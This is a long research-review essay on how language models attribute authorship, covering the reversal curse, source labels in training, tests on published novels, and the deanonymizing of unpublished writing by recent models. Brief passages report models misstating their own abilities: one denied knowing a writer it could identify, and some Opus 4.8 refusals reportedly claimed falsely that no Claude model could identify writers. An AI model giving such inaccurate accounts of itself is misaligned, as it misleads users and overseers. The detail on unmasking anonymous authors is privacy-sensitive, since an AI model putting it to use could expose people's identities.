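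In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) analyzed a single-layer network to explain why reversal fails. They proved that training in one direction gives the correct name the same score as every other candidate, which matches what Berglund and colleagues observed in GPT-3. They also proved that adding seemingly useless sentences to the training data, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", lifts the correct name's score above the others. When they did this with a pretrained model of about a billion weights, its accuracy on reversed questions rose from near zero to 50%. The proof assumes that the network represents a relation and its reverse as exact opposites. It's an open question whether a large model represents "wrote" and "was written by" this way.

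In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models to fill in hidden words. The models could then answer reversed questions, with accuracy from 16.7% to 100% across three datasets. But accuracy dropped to 0% on all three when the hidden words never included the answer to the reversed question. The researchers also compared the models' internal activity for each fact and its reverse, and the two looked like separate entries with no simple shared pattern. A model might therefore list "Two Clocks" among Harrow's works but be unable to name her when given the essay, because each answer would depend on its own entry.

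That account is hard to reconcile with the result of Ma and colleagues, who never showed their model a description followed by the matching name. But their extra sentences did train the model to produce the name, so the two teams may agree on part of the explanation.

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, attribute models' trouble with reversing facts to the way they handle names. When each person was represented as a single symbol, ordinary networks learned to reverse facts well, usually ranking the right answer at or near the top. Real names consist of several tokens, and many people share them. They argue that a network represents a person differently when reading the name than when predicting it, and that learning about one person disturbs what it has stored about people with similar names. They built a new kind of model that could reverse facts despite multi-part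 names, but its performance fell as more entities shared a first or last name. If they are right, learning about a famous Martin Dell might disturb what a model has stored about a lesser-known writer called Martina Dell.

### Labelling each document with its source

Developers could also attach a source label to every training document and teach the model to reproduce it. Khalifa and colleagues tried this with 100,000 short documents, each mixing biographical facts about several fictitious people. Each label combined the first three letters of those people's surnames. They then tested their model, which had 1.1 billion weights, on documents it had never practiced citing. When it answered a question correctly, its first-choice citation was right 47.3% of the time.

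To get that result, the team had to repeat the label after every sentence, which increased the training text by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary prose. A single label at the start or end of the document worked poorly, and a byline is usually a single label at the start. Khalifa and colleagues think the model ties such a label to the whole document, whereas a question concerns one fact. A label at the end did work if the model first wrote out the rest of the document from memory, but this makes every answer longer.

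In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used more realistic text: Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and newly written fictional documents. They labelled each document with its title. In ordinary labelling, they added the title at the end. In what they call active indexing, they also generated new training text that restated the facts in different ways and trained the model to link them to the title. The table shows how often a model with 7 billion weights gave the right title for the fictional documents.

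| Training | Given the whole document | Given part of it | Given a question and the model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title at the end | 27.0% | 5.8% | 7.8% |
| Title at the end, more repetition | 74.6% | 10.6% | 6.0% |
| Active indexing | 95.2% | 72.8% | 54.2% |

As the middle row shows, repeating the documents nearly tripled the model's ability to name a document from its full text, but the model still usually failed when given only part of one. The partial-text test is probably the closest any of these experiments comes to a librarian trying to identify the source of a single paragraph. Training on varied generated text solved most of the problem, but in the main experiment Huang and colleagues had to add 2.75 billion tokens of it to a collection of 390 million.

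They also gave GPT-4.1, a much larger commercial model, a few examples of how to cite and asked it the same kinds of questions. On scientific papers, it scored 93.0% for the accuracy of its answers and 0.0% for its citations. The comparison is a little unfair, because the smaller models could choose only from a list of valid titles, while GPT-4.1 had to produce titles without one. Even so, it shows that a model can answer questions about a subject accurately without being able to cite the paper in question.

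Some developers already label sources during pretraining, but they do it to make training more efficient. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put each page's web domain in front of its text. A model with 1.6 billion weights trained this way matched an ordinarily trained one while using 33% less data. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports a similar reduction with full web addresses, which let a model trained on 60 billion tokens match one trained on 100 billion without them. Labels for topic or quality brought no noticeable speed-up. *Beyond URLs* (2025) also found that full addresses helped more than domains alone.

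Putting a label before a text teaches the model what to expect from a source, but not how to identify the source from the text, which is the reversal problem again. Gao and colleagues didn't train their models to predict the labels, because early tests suggested that this slightly hurt performance. Developers who want cheaper training therefore have a reason to choose a format that does little to help models identify a text's source.

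*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a large model trained with this kind of labelling. Its developers put the content type, language, domain and source before each training text. For roughly the first 3.8 trillion tokens, the model learned to predict these labels as well as the text, but it had to predict them before seeing the text. The developers added the labels to make the text easier to predict, and their account of the labels includes no test of whether the model can cite sources. The successful citation experiments used codes or titles as labels and models with at most 14 billion weights, so none of them shows a frontier model naming the author of a text it learned in pretraining.

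### From short facts to a page of prose

Most of these experiments use small or old models and facts that fit in one sentence. "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies*" works much like a title because it identifies one person and gives no other clue. Applying the results to questions about titles therefore seems reasonable, but applying them to a page of prose is more speculative.

Golovneva and colleagues give one example with real text. GPT-4 and Llama 2 could both supply the line that follows "Gave proof through the night" in the American national anthem. Asked for the line before "O say does that star-spangled banner yet wave", the same pair in reverse, both gave the wrong one. A model that can't recall the previous line of such a famous text may well have trouble recalling the name on a book's title page when given a paragraph from chapter nine. But this is a single example from 2024, and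 a book's author may be named in many places besides the title page.

Prose also contains clues of style that a one-line description of an invented composer lacks. Prolific writers' names also appear before, after and inside their texts, so a model gets practice at predicting the text from the name and the name from the text. To find out how much the order matters for style, researchers could run an experiment that none of these studies did. They would train two copies of a large model on Harrow's two hundred columns, with her byline above each column in one copy and below it in the other, then ask both who wrote a new paragraph.

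## Tests with passages from published books

Most of the training experiments used invented facts, which let researchers control what a model learned. Outsiders can only guess which real books a model trained on, but they can fairly safely assume that these include a famous old novel. Project Gutenberg, a free online library, has put thousands of out-of-copyright books on the web, and collections of training text often include them. Asking a model who wrote a page of *Pride and Prejudice* therefore tests whether it can name the author of text it has probably trained on.

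For an early test in *On the Limitations of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Adewumi, Habib and colleagues (2024) split the ten most downloaded books on Project Gutenberg in March 2024 into 400-word chunks and asked three open-weight models, "Who is the author of this text?" They read a random sample of 162 answers per book (all 67 for the short *A Doll's House*) and labelled each correct, wrong or unknown. Mixtral 8x7B, the largest model, was right about 72% of the time, Llama 2 13B about 42% and Gemma 7B about 31%.

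These averages combine very different results for individual books. Mixtral named the right author for every sampled chunk of Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice* and Charles Dickens's *Great Expectations*. For *The Adventures of Roderick Random*, by the eighteenth-century Scottish novelist Tobias Smollett, it was right on 17 chunks and wrong on 141, and it gave no usable answer on 4.

### Scoring the wrong names

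Adewumi and colleagues proposed a single score for such results, the Simple Hallucination Index, which runs from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). The preprint defines it as:

SHI = wrong ÷ (wrong + unknown) × (1 − correct ÷ total)

For Mixtral on *Roderick Random*, that gives:

141 ÷ (141 + 4) × (1 − 17 ÷ 162) = 0.972 × 0.895 = 0.87

The formula simplifies to the share of answers that were wrong. The total is the sum of the correct, wrong and unknown answers, so the second factor equals (wrong + unknown) ÷ total. Multiplying the two factors leaves wrong ÷ total, or 141 ÷ 162. Adewumi, Habib and colleagues (2025) define the index this way in the published version. The change also fixes a small flaw, since the older formula divides zero by zero when a model gets everything right, as Mixtral did with Austen.

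It makes sense to count wrong names separately from unknowns, which plain accuracy doesn't do, but the evidence offered for the index is weak. Adewumi and colleagues cite its strong negative correlation with accuracy, −0.9996 for Mixtral. But Mixtral's answer was unknown only 20 times out of 1,525, so its share of wrong answers was almost exactly one minus its accuracy, which made a correlation near −1 almost inevitable.

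A model can also get a perfect score by never answering. On Smollett's *Ferdinand Count Fathom*, Gemma scored 0.25 and Mixtral 0.83, where lower is better, even though Mixtral named Smollett 23 times and Gemma never did. Gemma gave 41 wrong names and 121 unknowns. A librarian who has been given a name needs to know what share of the names a model gives are wrong. On this book, it was 100% for Gemma and 85% for Mixtral.

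The label "unknown" covers blank outputs as well as admissions of ignorance, and also one reply in which Llama 2 made up a multiple-choice question about the passage and answered that instead. On the first attempt, Llama 2 returned nothing for 229 of the 306 chunks of *Pride and Prejudice*, but for only 105 of the 477 chunks of *Roderick Random*. If blanks were a sign of ignorance, the less famous *Roderick Random* should have had the larger share of them. After up to two reworded prompts, the Austen sample came to 95 correct, 3 wrong and 64 unknown. Llama 2's accuracy on Austen was therefore only 59%, but when it named an author, it was right 97% of the time.

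### Why Smollett?

The preprint did not explain Smollett's results. All three of his novels had been downloaded about twice as often as *Great Expectations*, which the models handled much better. For the published version, Adewumi and colleagues counted how often Wikipedia mentions each title.

| Book | Downloads in the month | Wikipedia mentions | Mixtral correct | Llama 2 correct | Gemma correct |
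|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Great Expectations* | 19,251 | 2,489 | 100% | 81% | 46% |
| *Pride and Prejudice* | 77,172 | 1,588 | 100% | 59% | 77% |
| *Middlemarch* | 50,920 | 362 | 98% | 61% | 9% |
| *Tom Jones* | 37,986 | 128 | 90% | 40% | 2% |
| *Humphry Clinker* | 38,788 | 46 | 29% | 1% | 0% |
| *Roderick Random* | 38,561 | 30 | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| *Ferdinand Count Fathom* | 39,848 | 6 | 14% | 2% | 0% |

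Across all ten books, accuracy rose with Wikipedia mentions, with correlations between 0.68 and 0.86 depending on the model, but not with downloads. That seems reasonable, because downloads measure what people wanted to read in one month, while mentions roughly indicate how much people have written *about* a book. A novel's full text may give its author's name only on the title page. Many essays, study guides and film reviews mention Dickens alongside Pip and Miss Havisham, but far fewer pages mention Smollett alongside Roderick Random. A model could therefore train on every word of *Roderick Random* and still have few examples linking it to Smollett. This is only a hypothesis, since the study didn't examine the models' training data.

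The correlations also rest on very few authors. Without Smollett, Mixtral's accuracy varies only between 90% and 100%, although the number of mentions varies almost twentyfold. *Tom Jones* has just 128 mentions, but Mixtral's accuracy on it was 90%. Smollett may have a further disadvantage, because Henry Fielding and Jonathan Swift are better-known writers from roughly the same period, and models favor famous names. Llama 2 credited one passage to Swift and said it came from *Gulliver's Travels*, which was not among the ten books.

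*Looking for the Inner Music* (Hicke and Mimno, 2025) found similar results with more writers. It used single sentences of 20 to 50 words from 81 novels by 27 writers, published between 1839 and 1937. Llama 3 8B, without fine-tuning for the task, named the right author for 33% of the sentences. A model that gave the same name every time would have scored about 4%. Llama identified 88% of the sentences by Dickens but only 1.3% of those by Marie Corelli, a bestselling Victorian who has few readers today. The correlation between accuracy for an author and the length of that author's Wikipedia page was 0.65.

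When Hicke and Mimno fine-tuned the model on other sentences by the same 27 writers, its accuracy on Corelli rose to 62%. Some of the test sentences came from novels also used in fine-tuning, so the model may have learned her characters as well as her style. Still, the original model probably had trouble because it linked her prose only weakly to her name, not because her prose lacked clues. Fine-tuning also lowered accuracy on Dickens to 44%, perhaps by overwriting some of what the model had stored.

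Fine-tuning also changed which writers got the credit. The correlation with fame disappeared, and most wrong answers now named one of a few writers, including George Gissing, the sixth least famous of the 27 by length of Wikipedia page. The fine-tuning data included every writer equally often, so fame no longer gave Dickens an advantage. That fits the Bayesian account, though it doesn't explain why Gissing in particular became a default answer.

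Newer models still do better with famous authors. Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, asked eleven models who wrote published quotations. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 named the right author for about 25–27% of the quotations in one set and 21–23% in another. Both models ran with reasoning turned off, which may have lowered their scores. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of Google results for the author's name. When the prompt asked only for the context in which a quotation was written, GPT-5.1 gave the right name half as often, so it was leaving out names it could have produced.

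The number of Google results for a writer is an imperfect measure of what a model has learned about them. When Berman and colleagues matched authors of different races and genders by this number, both models were still about ten points more accurate for White men than for any other group. Desai and colleagues found that, for later frontier models, the model's rating of how familiar a writer was predicted accuracy better.

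Sometimes a model recognizes an author without being asked. In *What is Good?*, Moëll (2026) asked DeepSeek R1 to judge the literary quality of 30 texts, then examined its reasoning. In this tiny sample, the model again identified only famous writing. It named the author or work for four of five passages of classic fiction and two of five pieces of celebrated journalism, but for none of the twenty news reports, blog posts and forum comments.

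### What a correct name proves

Hicke and Mimno took Llama 3's correct answers as a sign that it had memorized the novels. The only other explanation they saw was that it recognized the writers' styles, but they thought it unlikely that the model had a stylistic profile of each of the 27 writers. Their prompt told the model that the passage was in its training data and that it had to guess.

The argument does not account for character names. A model can attribute a sentence that mentions Miss Havisham to Dickens even if it has never processed a page of *Great Expectations*, because many other texts connect the two names. One of the two examples in Hicke and Mimno's prompt mentions Mrs. Bennet and Mr. Bingley. Hicke and Mimno tested the effect of hiding proper nouns, but on the fine-tuned models, so nobody knows how much of the original 33% depended on names.

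Srivastava, Korukluoglu and colleagues (2025), in *OWL*, measured that effect directly. They gave a range of models short passages from 20 well-known English books, including *Dune*, *1984* and a Harry Potter novel, and asked for the title and author. The passages appeared in the original English, in published Spanish, Turkish and Vietnamese translations, and in new machine translations into six languages, such as Yoruba and Tahitian, for which the researchers found no published version. In one condition, each passage contained a single character's name, and in another, a blank marker replaced the name. The table gives the average accuracy across models.

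| Passages | Name present | Name masked |
|---|---|---|
| Original English | 63.8% | 33.6% |
| Published translations | 47.2% | 13.3% |
| New machine translations | 36.5% | 6.7% |

Replacing one character's name with a marker reduced the models' correct answers by nearly half in English and by about four fifths in the new translations. The damage to the text doesn't seem to be the cause, because accuracy was similarly low on intact passages that had never contained a name, especially in translation. The larger drop in translation makes sense if the models rely on names and wording. A name often survives translation largely unchanged, but the author's exact words don't, so hiding the name in a translated passage leaves the models little to use.

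The new translations also suggest that a model can identify a passage's book and author without having memorized the passage. Nobody had published these versions before, so the models could not have memorized them, yet GPT-4o identified the book and author 69% of the time when the name was present. When Srivastava and colleagues shuffled the words within each passage, accuracy on the translated passages fell by only about 3 to 8 points. A model that needed to match a stored sequence of words should have done much worse. A handful of distinctive words, often including a name, seems to be enough to identify the book and author.

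The 33.6% for English with the name masked is better evidence that models recognize wording, but it doesn't measure that alone. The passage still contains place names and invented terms, such as the name of a planet or a potion, that could identify the book, and the plot may be recognizable too.

As a check, the same team tested the models on books published in 2024, and accuracy was close to zero. They take this as a sign that the models had trained on the older books. The result is weaker evidence about whether models recognize style, because an answer counted only if both the title and the author were right. A model that recognized a novelist's style would still fail if its training data didn't include the new novel's title. Even with the older books, the models gave the right author but the wrong title about 11% of the time, often by choosing the wrong Harry Potter novel, so scores for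 the author alone would be higher.

A model can name the right author of a passage but support the answer with a detail from another of the author's books. In the Adewumi study, Llama 2 correctly credited a passage of *Crime and Punishment* to Fyodor Dostoevsky and mentioned two of the characters, but it placed the passage in a chapter called "The Pro and the Contra". The chapters of that novel have no titles, but Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov* has a section called "Pro and Contra".

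Poems have fewer fictional characters that could reveal the author. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Neo-Classic*, had models choose the author of a classical Chinese poem from four names. DeepSeek-V3.2 chose correctly for 84% of poems from a broad selection of Tang dynasty poetry and for 96% from *Three Hundred Tang Poems*, the best-known anthology. On new poems in the same forms by living writers, it scored 34–37%, while random guessing would score 25%. Zhang and colleagues attribute such gaps to memorization, but the model might have recognized the Tang poets' styles without remembering the particular poems. The living writers appeared under pseudonyms, so the model had no stored information about them and could learn their styles only from examples in the prompt.

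Hicke and Mimno's assumption about style may still be roughly right for a 2024 model as small as Llama 3 8B, but it doesn't hold for the latest models, which can name the writers of texts they can't have memorized. In either case, a correct name shows only that the model connects *something* in the passage with the author. Scores on famous novels are therefore a poor guide to how a model will do with Ines Harrow's essay "Two Clocks", which leaves its miller unnamed and has no study guide.

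### Stored passages and their authors

Some models store long passages of books. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, examined 200 books and 14 models. Most of the models had not memorized most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had stored *1984* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* almost in full. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, found long passages of copyrighted books in three commercially developed models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. The more ratings a book had on Goodreads, the more of it the models had stored (correlation 0.70). In normal use GPT-4o reproduced very little of this text, so a model's failure to recite a book is weak evidence that the book isn't in its weights.

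No study appears to have compared, passage by passage, a model's ability to reproduce a text with its ability to name the author. Such a comparison would distinguish errors that look identical to a user. If a model can continue a paragraph by Smollett word for word but credits it to Fielding, it has stored the text but failed to connect it to its author. If it can't continue the paragraph either, the wrong name is probably a guess.

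A poet's fame doesn't show how well a model can recall his verse. In *GhazalBench*, Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) gave models a poet's name and the first line of a couplet by Hafez or Saadi, two of the most celebrated Persian poets, and asked for the second line. GPT-5.2 succeeded on 44.5% of the Hafez couplets but only 2.6% of the Saadi ones. The models were much better at choosing the right line from three options than at producing it. Because the prompt supplied the poet's name, the test doesn't show whether GPT-5.2 could have named Saadi from his verse.

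*OWL* comes closest to the missing comparison. Srivastava and colleagues asked models to name the book and author, fill in a masked character's name and, separately, continue the passage, but they report overall scores rather than results for each passage. On the English passages, GPT-4o gave the right title and author 92.3% of the time when the passage included the character's name, but it supplied that name only 38.6% of the time when it was masked. For at least half of the passages, then, it could identify the book and its author but could not supply the missing name. The scores don't show how often a model reproduces an author's words exactly but credits them to somebody else.

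## Tests with new or unpublished writing

A model that names Dickens as the author of a passage may have learned that from a study guide. The training data can't contain a byline for a text that was never published, so a correct name has to come from the style, the content or some clue about the user.

### Piper's drafts

In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper described testing Claude Opus 4.7 shortly after Anthropic released it in April 2026. She gave it 125 words of an unpublished column about the television series *Servant of the People*, and it named her as the most likely author. She then tried other kinds of writing and compared its answers with those of ChatGPT and Gemini.

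| Unpublished text | Opus 4.7 | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column, 125 words | correct | Matt Yglesias | Scott Alexander |
| School progress report | correct | Freddie deBoer | Duncan Sabien |
| Film review | correct | correct | Ursula Vernon |
| Fantasy novel, about 500 words | correct | K. J. Parker | not reported |
| College application essay, 15 years old | correct | correct | not reported |

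All the wrong names belong to people who have published a lot, as the Bayesian account predicts when a passage contains too little evidence to identify its author. Yglesias is a reasonable guess for a political column, and Parker for a fantasy novel. A week earlier, the older Opus 4.6 had attributed the film review to Elizabeth Sandifer, another published writer.

Piper tried to rule out leaks from her own account. She had memory switched off and used a private mode, and she got the same result through Anthropic's programming interface, as did a friend on his computer. When one of her readers repeated the test, the model at first named Alexander and Yglesias. The reader then noticed that most of the wrong guesses came from a list of favourite writers in the reader's saved preferences. After the reader deleted the list, Opus 4.7 repeatedly named Piper. A false attribution can therefore come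 from names that the software adds to the model's prompt, even when nothing stored in the weights is wrong. Desai and colleagues ran into a similar problem when Claude Code quoted the account holder's email address while attributing a text that the account holder had written.

Another reader suggested that Opus 4.7 may have learned to guess Piper whenever someone sets this puzzle, because she gives it to each new model and few other people do. That could help explain why the model recognized an essay she wrote as a teenager, but it can't explain why the model identified other people. The essay's topic may also have been a clue, since it is about competitive debating, which she has written about publicly.

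The most revealing mistakes involved writing by Piper's friends. When she pasted in private channel messages from a friend with little public writing, Opus 4.7 named two other members of the channel, one of them Piper. Given more passages, it named more mutual friends, and it credited a different friend's writing to yet another friend. In these cases, the model named someone close to the real author who had more writing online. Piper thinks that people pick up habits of style from their social circle, but shared interests and vocabulary could have the same effect, and her test can't separate the two explanations.

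The explanations that came with correct names were often nonsense. ChatGPT's explanation for one answer was that the college essay was clearly by somebody who would go on to explain complex policy ideas for a living.

### Replications and near misses

Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* (2026) quotes the journalist Megan McArdle, who gave Opus 4.7 shorter and shorter excerpts of her unpublished fiction. To identify her, it needed 1,441 words of a romance novel that she began almost 20 years ago and 1,132 words of a more recent science fiction novel. A column in a writer's usual genre evidently contains much more evidence of authorship per word than a novel does.

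Fame on that scale may not be necessary. In *Claude knows who you are*, Stevens (2026) calls himself one of the most minor personalities on the internet, yet Opus 4.7 identified him reliably. His sample included two new paragraphs about Brazilian jiu-jitsu, a subject he had hardly ever written about. When he asked the model directly, it denied knowing who he was. Desai and colleagues later found the same mismatch between identification and denial for some Reddit accounts.

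In *A case study on truesight capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7*, Järviniemi asked the model 30 times who had written two short chat messages, one of which mentioned a list of about 20 Finns. Opus 4.7 answered "Olli Järviniemi" 12 times and, wrongly, "Kaj Sotala" 17 times. Sotala is also a Finn who writes on the forum LessWrong, and he is probably better known to the model. His share rose to 23 out of 30 when the prompt gave the model less evidence, with only one of the messages, in the original Finnish.

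The one remaining answer among the first 30 was "Oliver Järviniemi". The name of Oliver Habryka, another member of the forum, appeared in the model's written reasoning in 14 of the 30 attempts, and Järviniemi suspects that Opus recognized the right person but failed to produce the right first name. If so, a model can invent an author by getting only part of a real author's name right.

Testing the Bayesian account requires measuring the prior separately. Järviniemi nearly did this by submitting a single sentence about a topic that had come up in a conversation with the writer's mother. When Opus 4.7 agreed to guess, its most common answer seemed to be Scott Alexander. Nothing in the sentence identifies its writer, so the answer presumably reflects the prior, at least when users present a text as this kind of experiment.

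In another of these tests, Järviniemi tried to separate style from subject. Opus 4.7 consistently identified the author of a 500-word piece on the philosophy of science, so Järviniemi cut sentences from the end until it no longer did. Removing one sentence lowered the score from 6 out of 12 to 0 out of 12. That sentence described a worry about how other people would react to an argument, so its tone may have mattered more than its topic. But cutting until the model fails will always single out some sentence, so this one may not have been special.

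Other attempts suggest that the model often identifies a writer's community before the writer. One blogger asked it for five guesses at who wrote each of five recent posts. The right name came first every time, but the other names all belonged to the same online circle, and one appeared on all five lists despite that writer's quite different style. The model may have narrowed the candidates to the circle and then used the subject to choose, or it may equally have recognized the blogger at once and filled the list with similar people. Another user reported four successes and four failures, and thought the subject matter explained the successes.

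Mills, in *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous*, argues that a model matches text against writers who have a large online presence, and that it attributes writing by others in Piper's niche to Piper. Mills has blogged under his own name for more than ten years but predicts that Claude couldn't name him within ten tries, even from a month of daily anonymous posts. Stevens seems to be a counterexample to the claim about fame, though LessWrong may count for more in training data than an equally active blog elsewhere. These trials can't establish how common either result is, because the writers picked their own texts and people are more likely to publish a surprising success than an unremarkable failure.

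### Why Opus 4.8 named fewer people

Anthropic released Opus 4.8 six weeks after Opus 4.7, and users who repeated the test found that the newer model declined to guess much more often. Opus 4.7 had usually identified one blogger, but Opus 4.8 never did, even when it guessed. Opus 4.8 identified another writer from 500 words of a forthcoming post, but it failed to name that writer in its first twenty guesses about a different piece, which Opus 4.7 had attributed correctly right away. Some refusals reportedly included the false claim that no Claude model could identify writers this way.

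Users proposed three explanations for Opus 4.8's failures. Post-training may have taught the model to decline to name authors while leaving the ability in its weights. Some people suspected this because the model's reasoning would mention people very close to the author and then end in "I don't know", though a model that was unsure would also list such people. Alternatively, the ability may have shrunk because Anthropic changed the training data, for instance by adding more machine-written text. Users also suggested that Opus 4.8 was a weaker model in some respects, since it scored lower on VendingBench 2, which doesn't test authorship.

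Opus 4.8 seems unlikely to have become worse at judging style in general. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 860 documents and asked whether the prose and the ideas in each came from a human or an AI. Opus 4.8 judged the prose correctly 81% of the time, compared with 84% for Opus 4.7, and was slightly better on the ideas. Extra caution would explain the refusals, but it can't easily explain the wrong guesses, because a more cautious model should be right more often when it does give a name. The evidence for those wrong guesses comes from very few people. Settling the matter would require comparing the model before and after post-training, which only Anthropic can do.

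Caution alone can keep a model from naming many writers it could identify. Desai and colleagues gave the later model Claude Fable 5.2 the same 500 Reddit comments under four combinations of prompt and software. Under the most reticent combination, it named a user for 34 comments and was right about 22 of them, or 65%. Under the least reticent, it named a user for 480 and was right about 181, or 38%. The most reticent combination therefore produced 159 fewer correct names and 287 fewer wrong ones. Nearly all the refusals under that combination cited the harm a wrong attribution could do.

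### Six sets of texts

Desai and colleagues assembled 18,677 texts that the models could not have seen with their authors' names. The largest set is 15,136 reviews that 3,342 people wrote for the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had been public. Co-author Hal Daumé III, who had been the conference's program co-chair, ran these tests alone so that his colleagues had no access to the reviews. Four other co-authors and two doctoral students contributed 398 of their own confidential reviews.

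The remaining texts were public but new. The team collected signed peer reviews from 47 journals, computational linguistics papers, short stories and novel excerpts, and Reddit comments of at least 200 words. All appeared online after September 22, 2026, the release date of Opus 5.5. Fable 5.2 came out in November, but its knowledge cutoff was in June.

Each model received one text and had no search tools, list of candidates or writing samples. The researchers asked it to name the author even if it was unsure, list the clues it used, and give a confidence between 0 and 1. They had removed bylines, email addresses and similar giveaways from the texts but left in citations of the author's own work. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

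| Texts | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,136 ICML reviews | 55.5 | 48.8 | 37.7 | 22.3 | 5.4 |
| 398 confidential reviews | 56.0 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 9.3 | 2.5 |
| 1,559 published reviews | 21.4 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 13.0 | 5.7 |
| 120 papers | 46.2 | 34.7 | 31.7 | 22.5 | 7.6 |
| 206 stories | 32.0 | 19.9 | 18.7 | 22.8 | 2.4 |
| 1,258 Reddit comments | 31.1 | 16.8 | 10.0 | 5.2 | 5.3 |

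The scores depend partly on how answers were marked. For papers, naming any co-author counted as correct. For the ICML reviews, the team accepted abbreviated first names and missing middle names. Exact matching would lower Fable 5.2's score to 50.2%. AI-written text may partly explain why the published reviews look unusually hard. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-generated text, labelled almost half of them AI-written, and Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for only 3.5% of those, compared with 39.3% of the rest. Ninety of the reviews came from the Nature family of journals, whose reviewers are often prominent, and Fable 5.2 named 78% of their authors.

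Fable 5.2 correctly named the author of 31% of the Reddit comments but identified only 26% of the users even once, because the most active users write more of the comments and are also easier to identify. It did much better on some subjects than others, naming the author of 79% of comments in a forum about the C++ programming language and 13% in a forum about anthropology. The team looked for forums with long posts, so the forums are not a random sample of Reddit.

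Fable 5.2 also did better with longer stories, identifying the writer for 14% of those under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000. Piper could be identified from 125 words because of who she is and what she was writing about, so most writers should not expect the same result.

### Style, subject or both

Even for a new text, a correct name doesn't prove that the model recognized the prose, because some texts contain strong clues to who wrote them. Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer for 80% of the published reviews in which reviewers cited their own work, and for 17% of the others. Only 106 of the 1,559 reviews contained such a citation, so those reviews can't account for most of the correct answers. Desai and colleagues don't give the same breakdown for the ICML reviews.

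A model can also guess who wrote a text by knowing who works on the subject. This often works for papers. Opus 5.5 named a co-author for 12% of papers from five keywords, 53% from the title and abstract, and 76% from the full text. It rarely works for published reviews. Given the title and abstract of the paper under review, Opus 5.5 correctly guessed the reviewer 2.0% of the time, compared with 28.4% when it had the review itself.

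The review must therefore contain a clue that the topic doesn't provide, which could be an argument, a pet concern or a professional background as easily as a turn of phrase. In one case, Fable 5.2 correctly named Caspar Kaiser as the reviewer of a paper for *Nature Sustainability*. The clues it listed included the reviewer's self-description as a wellbeing researcher, a specialist reading of a debate about income and happiness, and British spelling with faintly non-native syntax.

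Rewriting the texts is a better way to estimate how much attribution depends on wording. Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite each text to make its author's style less identifiable while keeping the content, then asked Opus 5.5 who wrote the new versions.

| Texts | Original | Rewritten (average of two versions) |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential reviews | 41.2% | 15.6% |
| Published reviews | 20.8% | 14.8% |
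| Reddit comments | 16.8% | 10.4% |
| Stories | 20.1% | 16.4% |
| Papers | 34.7% | 31.4% |

Opus 5.5 lost well over half of its correct answers on confidential reviews but hardly any on papers, which suggests that it identified the reviews largely by their wording and the papers largely by their content. Its accuracy on stories held up surprisingly well, given that literary style is what readers notice most, but plot and theme also survive a rewrite. The comparison is imperfect because a rewritten text may read as machine-written, which makes every model worse at naming a human author, and the rewriting may also have removed some content. Still, the results suggest that recent models use both wording and content, in proportions that vary with the type of text.

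### Which authors a model can name

The strongest predictor of success was whether the model already knew of the author. Desai and colleagues asked for each familiarity rating twice, on a scale from 0 to 3, and averaged the answers. Fable 5.2 identified none of the ICML reviews by people it rated 0 and 76% of those by people it rated 3. Opus 5.5 identified 56% of stories by authors with an average rating of at least 1.5, and 1 of the 135 stories by everyone else.

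On Reddit, the familiarity ratings were also a better predictor than the number of recent posts of whether Opus 5.5 could identify an account. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the ratings scored 0.89 at separating the accounts the model could identify from those it couldn't, and the post count scored 0.78. Even among accounts that posted about equally often, Opus 5.5 was much better at identifying the ones it rated familiar. A researcher without access to the training data can therefore learn something about what a model has stored by asking the model to rate its familiarity.

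The librarian with Ines Harrow's essay can't use this directly, because the researchers asked about the true author and the librarian doesn't know who that is. She could ask how familiar the model is with the name it has just given her, but Piper's results suggest that wrong names also tend to be familiar ones. If the model had answered "Martin Dell", a high rating for Dell would prove little. A low rating for Harrow would be more useful, because it would mean the model was unlikely to name her even if she had written the essay.

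The team tested models on 442 Reddit comments from 216 accounts, varying how much computation the models used for reasoning before they answered. More reasoning helped most with writers a model knew only a little about.

| Familiarity with the account | Fable 5.2, lowest and highest effort | Opus 5.5, lowest and highest effort |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 0.0% → 7.7% | 0.0% → 0.5% |
| A little familiar | 8.0% → 38.2% | 11.2% → 33.6% |
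| Moderately familiar | 69.7% → 84.9% | 61.0% → 76.0% |
| Very familiar | 88.1% → 89.0% | 76.0% → 87.8% |

The size of Fable 5.2's improvement on slightly familiar accounts is uncertain because the group had only 19 accounts, but Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon also improved most in that group. The models' weights seem to contain weak links between these people and their writing that the models don't use when they answer quickly. If so, a quick wrong answer doesn't prove that the model lacks the information.

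A list of names has a similar effect. When the team gave Fable 5.2 the 3,672 names on ICML's public list of reviewers and told it to choose from them, its accuracy on a sample of 2,000 reviews rose from 55% to 76%. The highest possible score was 84% because some reviewers had opted out of the list, so the model picked the right person for about nine in ten of the reviews whose writers were listed. Many of its errors without the list must have been failures to come up with the name, which fits the finding by Lin and colleagues that models can often choose a name they can't recall unaided.

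### Low confidence that still helps

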